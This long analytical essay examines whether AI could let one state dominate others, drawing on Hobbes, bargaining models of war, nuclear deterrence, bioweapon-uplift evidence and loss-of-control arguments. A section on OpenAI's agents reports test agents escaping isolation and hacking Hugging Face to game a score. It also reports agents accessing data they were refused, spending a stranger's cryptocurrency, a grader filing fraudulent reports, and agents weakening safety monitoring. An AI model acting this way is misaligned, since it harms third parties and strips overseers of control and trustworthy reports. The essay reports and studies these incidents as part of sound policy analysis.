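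A state that leads in AI research still has to put the technology to use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States became the leading economy because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and used new machine tools in many industries. In 2023, Ding and Allan Dafoe argued that electricity changed armed forces in a similarly broad and gradual way, and that AI probably would too. Katzke and Futerman infer from this work that if AI develops gradually, a state can stay competitive without having the best models.

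The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption. Adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can change. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

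The rapid improvement of AI since they wrote does not refute a claim about adoption. A better reply is that AI could do some of the adopting. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories that build more robots. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in RAND's collection of papers, doubts that this would remove the delay. He points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, supply chains and an army that has learned to use it. Each of these involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

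Ding's theory allows for a decisive lead, but suggests it would come from how widely a country uses AI. He has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. If he is right, the gap between the two countries' armed forces could be much larger than the seven-month gap between their best models.

Hacking is the most likely exception to slow adoption, because a software attack needs no factory. In July, a British and an American government testing body published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Decoder reports that the leading American models produced complete working attacks in 20 of 41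 tasks and K3 in none. K3 could still attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own once given access.

America's lead in hacking therefore looks larger than its lead in general ability, though it may not last. UK AISI tested two other Chinese open-weight models on single skills and on long attacks against simulated networks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI concluded the hacking gap between open and closed models had shrunk that year.

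### Finding the submarines

Hacking and better weapons could defeat a great power outright only if they stopped it from firing its nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this in several ways. Improved sensors would find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border unnoticed and sabotage the nuclear weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

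Fearon replies that the attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. Even with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, the attacker's chance of destroying them all would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent.

The defender can also make the targets harder to find. Fearon cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that no computer may be able to combine data from many sensors reliably when an enemy is using decoys to fool them. If AI did make submarines easy to find in the oceans, Fearon notes, states could move their missile submarines into large inland waters such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where the enemy could not follow.

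He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Aschenbrenner mentions Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 missiles and drones. A defence that did as well against 1,000 nuclear warheads would let about ten through. Missiles can also change course at random, and an attacker can surround them with decoys. A state could also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities in advance.

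An attack on the command system is more worrying because it could disable many weapons at once, so the 100 chances in the calculation would no longer be independent. Fearon proposes cutting these systems off from other networks completely and sending orders using random codes printed on paper. He adds that a cyberattack on communications would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry handwritten letters from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government.

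Fearon admits that none of this would help against an AI that could control the minds of generals. He thinks planning for unlimited powers is pointless, since no policy could protect against them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They compare people who speculate about how superintelligence might disarm a country to gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

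They are right that nobody can be certain, but this gives no government a reason to expect its own attack to work. Fearon's argument is convincing for large arsenals with many hidden weapons. It is weaker for states with few warheads and no reliable submarines, and it assumes the defender has time to respond. A state that fell behind suddenly might lack both the money and the months needed to build decoys and move its submarines.

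### Outgrowing a nuclear rival

The leading state might try to win by outgrowing its rivals, without disarming anyone. Aschenbrenner thinks AI and robots could raise economic growth to tens of per cent a year. An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year would be nearly 14 times as large after a decade, while one that grew by 3 per cent would be only about a third larger. If the two had started out equal, the first would now be about ten times the size of the second.

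Before 1945, a state with ten times its rival's output could usually have conquered it. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons changed this. North Korea, his example, has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win because it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for survival usually does.

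A large lead in AI would matter more in disputes over less vital interests. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon expects AI to help early adopters seize or defend similar territory. China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that could never conquer Russia or China might still be able to dictate terms to most countries that lack nuclear weapons.

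### Why racing might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman grant the premise of advocates of racing that superintelligence would be decisive. They argue that the lead would have to come from a sudden leap, because rivals could match a slow advance or attack before it was complete. But a sudden leap also makes racing most dangerous.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to strike data centres and chip factories first, perhaps hoping to keep the war small. Secrecy would not solve this problem, because a rival whose spies got into the project would keep pace, leaving no decisive lead, and a rival whose spies were kept out would have more reason to attack. The winner would also own a machine able to defeat every army, including its own, and would have had very little time to learn to control it. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the machine would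 have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. An American victory could therefore end the democracy that advocates of racing want to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching the other's choice. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if the chance *p* that the other will hold back is above one in nine, because 10*p* is then greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*).

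But that result depends on a lone racer gaining little. If it got 9 instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. If it got more than 10, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and avoid a war might well value victory that highly. The argument is strongest against people who say that winning would settle everything but treat the dangers on the way as minor.

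Trust would also require each side to check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary civilian AI. In RAND's collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree. They say civilian and military AI are often the same technology, so inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets.

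### From anarchy to hierarchy

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but do not assume that superintelligence would be decisive. A state that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or build an AI that nobody can control. They have some doubts about the danger of war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But leaders might risk an attack if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

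The authors also question whether both superpowers are racing. China has not obviously tried, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China some of its powerful H200 chips. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. They would prefer the United States to share what it learns about AI safety, as it once told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

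Rendall and colleagues claim that a state with a decisive advantage "could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy". If one state could command all the others, they would no longer be sovereigns in Hobbes's sense. His claim that anarchy is milder among sovereigns than among individuals would not be false, but it would no longer apply, and everyone's safety would depend on how the winner chose to rule. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI beyond human control might rule instead.

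A smaller lead would leave the anarchy in place and make it more dangerous. Jaede thinks rough equality deters Hobbes's states, but it can do so only if rulers can see it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two rivals might therefore both believe they were ahead, and either might attack.

### What the defeated would lose

A decisive lead would not by itself bring back the misery of the state of nature, as long as the defeated could submit and go back to work. Aschenbrenner hopes to avoid conquest. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he proposes that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI. Most Chinese people could then go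 on working much as before, although only the American promise would protect them.

China's leaders might fight before the offer came, and a nuclear war would destroy much of what the deal was meant to preserve. The winner might also be a tyrant. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator with robot police, constant surveillance and AI systems that judge every citizen's loyalty, because such a ruler would never have to worry about rebellion. The ruler's subjects might be safe from foreign armies and still live in constant fear.

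A winner may also be unable to protect the people it has defeated. Mateusz argues that being much stronger than a country is not enough to control it, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Aschenbrenner uses Iraq's defeat in 1991 to show what a technological lead can do, but the coalition stopped after 100 hours and left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and removed him, but they could not keep order afterwards. By 2006 many people in Baghdad could not safely open a shop, despite the presence of the strongest army in the world. Well over 100,000 civilians died in the violence that followed the invasion.

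## Whether AI could kill or disempower whole populations, 2019–2026

Most Iraqis lived through the invasion of 2003 and the violence after it, so they could still work once somebody restored order. Hobbes's qualification depends on subjects outliving their sovereign's defeat, and millions in German-occupied Poland did not. AI might destroy a people without any conqueror intending it. It could give small groups the means to kill millions, or escape the control of the states that built it.

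### Bostrom's urn

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (*Global Policy*, 2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits luck rather than care for the fact that people have not drawn one yet. Atomic bombs, for example, happen to need materials that are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made one at home, governments could not have undone the discovery.

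He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about five times the share that died in the Second World War, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

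The world is semi-anarchic in Bostrom's sense because governments cannot reliably stop every serious crime inside their borders and no authority can reliably settle problems among states when their security is at stake. Motives also vary widely. Most people and governments look after their own interests, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

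The lack of any authority over states is the anarchy Hobbes described. He worried less about the weakness of governments at home. A country can survive a lot of theft, but it could not survive even one crime on the scale Bostrom has in mind.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how they would cause disaster:

| Bostrom's name | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | A few people who want mass destruction can cause it | Anyone can build an atomic bomb at home |
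| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by using devastating weapons | Each superpower could disarm the other without suffering retaliation |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Very many people each do a little damage | The climate reacts far more strongly to ordinary emissions |
| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | Inventors set off a disaster they did not foresee | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

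AI that helped one state disarm another would create a "safe first strike". AI that taught people to make weapons would bring the world closer to the "easy nukes" scenario, and Hobbes's remark that the weakest can kill the strongest would then apply to whole countries. An AI system that its builders wrongly believed they could control would resemble the "surprising strangelets" scenario.

The danger from easy nukes depends on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe. If *n* people have them, and each has an independent chance *q* of causing one in a given year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *q* is one in a million, that risk is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand such people and 63 per cent with a million. Nobody knows the value of *q*, and police work would lower it. But AI could greatly raise the risk by giving more people the means, even if nobody became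 more malicious.

Some groups do have a motive for mass killing. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The sect had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons had failed. Bostrom's readers worry more about biological weapons than stolen nuclear bombs because a contagious disease would spread beyond one city.

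### Novices in a laboratory

The best public evidence on whether AI gives beginners such skills comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

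Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the results were again consistent with no benefit. People with AI got further through the steps on average. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and those with AI found the AI less helpful as the weeks passed.

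This is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It provides little evidence about people who already have training, and AI has improved greatly since.

In its own assessments of newer models, Anthropic distinguishes models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon from models that could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It put Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, in the less dangerous group, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources. Anthropic reached the same verdict on the later Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

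Outsiders have criticised how Anthropic reaches these verdicts. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends heavily on tests that people have to run. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the higher threshold more recent than May. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company now asks only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts, and so might overlook other ways AI could help produce a new weapon.

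Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding its products safe, so its growing doubts about their safety are more credible. Still, a judgement about what a model could do is weaker evidence than a trial. A trial like Hong's that used 2026 models and trained participants would settle much more.

Safeguards on one company's models also protect nobody once another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect such releases to make large attacks by malicious groups much more likely. They doubt that better defences can keep up, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

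### Hacking and mass death

AI has made faster progress in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) and found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Mythos 5 improved on the Preview only modestly.

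On present evidence, hacking mainly threatens what Hobbes called industry, because hackers would find it harder to kill a population than to disrupt its work. In December 2015 an attack on Ukrainian power companies cut off electricity to about 230,000 people, and engineers restored it within hours. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, caused roughly 10 billion dollars of damage worldwide by wrecking computers at shipping, drug and other companies. Many people could die if AI helped attackers keep power and water off across a whole country for months, but nobody has come close to doing this.

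### How states could lose control

Loss of control would not require a malicious group. People who train an AI system reward its behaviour but cannot directly see its goals. Rendall and colleagues point out that many goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system that aims to help people and one that aims only for a high score will act alike until cheating becomes possible.

A mistaken goal makes an AI system dangerous because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, more freedom and nobody able to switch the system off. The system could do harm without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared the danger to an engineer flooding an anthill for a hydroelectric project.

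Tests should reveal a mistaken goal before it does harm, but advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. If the builders miss the problem and keep making the system more capable, it may become able to copy itself elsewhere, talk people out of stopping it, or offer its help to a foreign government with little to lose. States in a hurry would leave less time for safety research, and secrecy would keep outsiders from spotting mistakes.

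Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. Others have been less certain. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into six claims and put a probability on each, given the ones before it. He gave 65 per cent to people being able to build such systems by 2070, 80 per cent to strong incentives to do so, and 40 per cent to safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones. He then gave 65 per cent to some unsafe systems seeking power on a large scale, 40 per cent to their disempowering nearly everyone, and 95 per cent to this being a catastrophe:

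0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent the next year. Such estimates are sensitive to small changes in the probabilities behind them. If haste among states raised both the chance that unsafe systems seek power and the chance that they succeed to 80 per cent, multiplying all the probabilities together would give about 13 per cent.

Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would recognise what is right. Rendall and colleagues answer that it might do so and still not act on it. A more practical objection is that people can cut the power. This should work while a system depends on data centres whose owners know what it is doing, but it would stop working once copies ran undetected.

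Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue that nobody would put an AI system in charge of anything important before it had proved reliable in less important tasks. This is a good reason to expect failures to start small, but it depends on AI systems having only the powers that people choose to give them.

### What OpenAI's agents did

That assumption failed in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several AI agents on computers it had tried to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents, most of which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more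 than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. Most of the agents already had the answers by cheating, but they kept going because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. It did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

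OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. It had also run the tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later ran a similar test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. Its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity.

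OpenAI has published other cases. In October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had often taken months to discover them. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. Both had questioned in their written reasoning whether they should, before going ahead. A model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports. Later that month, ABC News reported two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

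These incidents support several steps in the argument about loss of control. The agents pursued a score that their makers never meant them to value above everything else. Some collected passwords and access because these might be useful later, which the argument predicts agents will do for almost any goal. They also took powers that nobody had granted them, which is a serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

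The incidents do not show AI systems trying to rule anyone. The agents were trying to pass a test, and some refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades such events by the scale and severity of the harm and by how hard it is to stop. The Hugging Face attack ranks low on both. The agents took a limited amount of private data, and no injuries have been reported. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the test runs and locked away the main model.

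The cases also don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and may have missed others. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list drawn mostly from public reports, says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Anthropic, however, rated the overall risk from misaligned behaviour in its Claude Opus 5 as "very low". Both judgements could be right, since one model being safe to use today may be weak evidence that a much more capable one built in a hurry would be safe.

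### If AI became a party to war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein asks what would happen if AI systems had roughly as much power as humanity, had goals that conflicted with ours, and could plan around what we would do. He starts by noting that most conflicts never become wars, because fighting destroys things both sides could have shared.

Suppose two sides are competing for resources worth 1. War would destroy a fraction *d* of them and give the rest to the winner. If side A has a chance *p* of winning, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and side B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to only 1 − *d*, so there is always some way to divide the resources that leaves both sides better off than fighting. If *p* is one half and war would destroy a fifth, each side expects 0.4 from fighting, so both do better with any deal that gives each more than 0.4.

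No deal is possible if both sides are too confident. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each demands at least 0.56, and their demands add up to more than there is to divide. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI, because test scores cannot be converted into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and many people will assume that a machine can only obey.

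Even if people and AI systems agreed on the odds of winning a conflict, they might not trust each other to keep a bargain. AI systems keep improving, so people could expect any terms they accepted now to get worse later, and might attack while they still had a chance. An AI system that foresaw this would have reason to strike first, as in Hobbes's account of distrust. Compromise over an off switch would be especially hard, because whichever side gave way would be weaker in every later dispute.

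A war between people and AI systems would be difficult to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. AI systems may have no civilians and no homeland, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. People would then have nothing comparable to threaten to deter attacks on their own civilians.

Hobbes writes in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that people cannot make covenants with beasts, because beasts do not understand speech. AI systems could understand the terms of a treaty, but Hobbes also thought that promises bind people only when they fear the consequences of breaking them. An AI system that was rapidly getting stronger would have less to fear each year. A defeated people could offer it their obedience, but it would have no reason to accept or to keep them alive unless doing so served its own goals.

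Goldstein suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities, letting AI systems own property and trade, or giving them a territory such as Antarctica. Trade would give both sides more to lose, and a border would give them a natural place to stop fighting. But property and territory would also make AI systems more powerful, which might cause the shift in power that Goldstein fears.

His analysis does not cover superintelligence, which he leaves out because he thinks it would no more bargain with people than people bargain with ants. It also depends on AI systems acting together against people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated on a large scale, but they got in each other's way and some stopped taking part. The attack is better evidence that AI systems can organise themselves than that they would form a side in a war.

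### Why victory would protect nobody

In most conquests, the winner's army keeps its own people fairly safe, but it can't protect them from disease. The influenza that spread during the last year of the First World War killed about 675,000 Americans, more than ten times as many as died in battle, although the United States was on the winning side. An engineered epidemic could also kill many of the people of whichever state or group released it. Computer attacks can spread across borders by accident too. NotPetya began in Ukraine but also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company.

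An uncontrolled AI system would probably endanger its makers first, since it would start on their computers. The state that won the AI race would have no obvious advantage over the state that lost. Governments also could not negotiate a surrender to a virus, as they can to a conqueror.

An AI system could disempower a population without killing it. If it took over every government but left people to farm and trade in peace, the misery Hobbes feared would not follow, just as it need not follow from an ordinary conquest. But people would live at the mercy of a ruler whose goals they had not managed to choose, and they would have no army to resist with if those goals changed.

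### A danger that rivals share

Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding an AI disaster because it would ruin them equally, unlike an ordinary war, in which one ruler's loss is often another's gain. They think the two countries could at least work together on safety research, so that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it.

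This reply is strongest against small groups that want to cause mass death, because no government gains from their success. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and the Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine. Yet the Soviet government was secretly preparing smallpox as a weapon, even after it signed a treaty banning biological weapons.

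Cooperation is harder when the dangerous project might bring victory. Suppose two states are each building a system that has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 19 per cent. If only one state stops, the risk falls to 10 per cent, but that state gives up the race. If both stop, the risk disappears. Each would prefer that both stop, but a ruler who expects the rival to continue may decide that reducing the risk by nine percentage points does not justify accepting defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent rather than fall behind. A ruler who thinks the true risk is close to zero would see little common interest in stopping.

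## Whether AI leaves states too little time, 2025–2026

A race to build AI could leave governments short of time in two ways. Power might shift between states so quickly that a government has only months to act before its rival becomes too strong to resist. Fighting might also move so quickly that leaders have no time to think between attacks. The first puts pressure on governments in peacetime, whereas the second matters most once a crisis has begun.

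### Why a weakening state might attack

Hobbes thought that people who distrust their neighbours do best to strike first. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains when this is true of states. Some bargain would always leave both sides better off than war, as in Goldstein's example of people and AI systems. But a state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today without being able to bind itself to keep them, and next year nobody will be able to stop it from demanding more. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

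A few assumptions turn this argument into a formula:

- Two states divide something worth 1 every year. Each counts next year's share as worth only *d* times this year's, where *d* is less than 1, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − *d*).
- The weakening state wins a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> if it fights this year and *p*<sub>2</sub> if it fights in any later year. The winner takes the whole stream.
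- Fighting costs the weakening state a share *k* of the stream, whether it wins or loses, and *k* is no larger than *p*<sub>2</sub>.
- Both states know these numbers and care only about the average result. No higher power enforces their promises.

If the weakening state fights now, it can expect (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *k*)/(1 − *d*). If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is everything, which is worth 1. From next year the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is *p*<sub>2</sub> − *k* a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + *d*(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *k*)/(1 − *d*). The weakening state attacks if fighting is worth more than that:

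(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *k*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d*(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *k*)/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and collecting terms gives:

*p*<sub>1</sub> − *d p*<sub>2</sub> > (1 − *d*)(1 + *k*)

Suppose the odds today are even, *d* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.12, and fighting now is worth 3 out of a total of 10. If the weakening state expects its odds to fall to 0.45, the left-hand side is 0.095, waiting can be worth up to 3.25, and the rising state can buy peace. If it expects them to fall to 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.275, waiting is worth at most 1.45, and the weakening state attacks.

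The same fall from 0.5 to 0.25 need not cause a war if it takes longer. At five percentage points a year for five years, the left-hand side never rises above 0.095, so the rising state can make an acceptable offer every year. A sudden shift is dangerous because the rising state has only one year's concessions to offset the declining state's permanent loss.

Neither state in this model misjudges the other or wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon points out that the weakening state need not expect an invasion, since it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Hobbes's distrust usually comes from not knowing what a neighbour intends, but in this model each government already understands the other perfectly, so better spies would not help.

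Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to one cause, a shift in power larger than what the two sides save by keeping the peace. In his version the weakening state makes the offers, so it keeps those savings and has more reason to wait. With even odds of winning, the same *d*, and a war that destroys a fifth of the stakes, it would attack only if it expected its odds to fall below about 17 per cent. A fall to 25 per cent, which causes war in Fearon's version, would not cause it here. How large a shift AI would have to cause to start a war therefore depends a good deal on which state makes the offers.

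The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon concludes that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war and was not the only cause. The United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking, despite Russell's urging. In the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not.

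One possible reason for such restraint, in the model, is that a rising state cannot demand more than everything, which limits what its rival can lose by waiting. With even odds and *d* at 0.9, no decline, however steep, would justify a war that did damage worth more than 40 per cent of the stakes. A nuclear war against a country able to retaliate would do far more damage than that, so attacking such a country makes sense only if the attacker expects to disarm it or to keep the fighting small.

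### How fast power might shift

Forecasts of AI progress differ by more than a decade. "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a great deal. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

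Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more cautious. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion of AI progress would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Although the two forecasts are of slightly different things, Erdil's median would give rivals about 14 years to bargain, while the AI Futures Project's forecast would give them little more than one.

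Recent evidence supports the faster forecasts. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone except company leaders had underestimated it. But these predictions were mostly about AI's capabilities and revenue. The model depends on a forecast of who would win a war, and nobody has scored forecasts of that kind.

*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of AI making research on submarine detection ten times faster by 2030. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles for most of the century. In this scenario, before the last of them was first deployed, the science of detecting it would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of its service. The example is an illustration and does not predict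 dates. But it shows a difficulty for military planners, because a navy that learns in 2032 that its submarines are becoming detectable cannot design and build a replacement by 2035.

Like Ding, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, holds that turning better AI into power would take work and might sometimes fail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. If CNAS is right, a state's odds of winning a war would fall more slowly than its rival's AI improved, giving both sides more years to make offers.

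But governments will act on what they expect, and they may expect a sharper fall than is coming. Karl Mueller, writing in RAND's collection on the AI race, thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than the actual rate of progress. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, infers from related RAND work that people who convince politicians AI will transform the world may be giving them a reason to attack. CNAS itself recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

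Sarah Kreps, another contributor to RAND's collection, takes the opposite view of speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and that a fast and open race could end that uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the problem, because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety.

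Kreps has a point about uncertainty, which is Fearon's other main explanation for war. States hide their strength and exaggerate their resolve, so two states may fight a war that neither would have chosen with full knowledge. But a shorter race would also shift power over fewer years, and a government that knew it was about to lose could have more reason to attack than one that was still unsure.

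### Threatening sabotage

If nuclear war is too destructive, a state that is falling behind might look for a less drastic option. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base *Superintelligence Strategy* on this possibility. They argue that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance of the Cold War.

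Sabotage could escalate in stages. Rivals might begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its software or damage its equipment. If this failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on its data centres, and finally bomb them. According to the proposal, such projects are so easy to disrupt that this kind of deterrence already exists. To keep it from turning into war, the proposal calls for governments to make clear which acts would bring which response, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell an ordinary project from a bid for dominance.

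In the bargaining model, the cause of war would disappear if both sides expected sabotage to succeed. Neither would then expect its odds of winning to collapse, and a failed bid for dominance would only waste money. Sabotage would also be a much smaller act than an invasion.

But sabotage leaves leaders less time than second-strike capability did. A country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, perhaps on poor evidence, because afterwards it may be too late.

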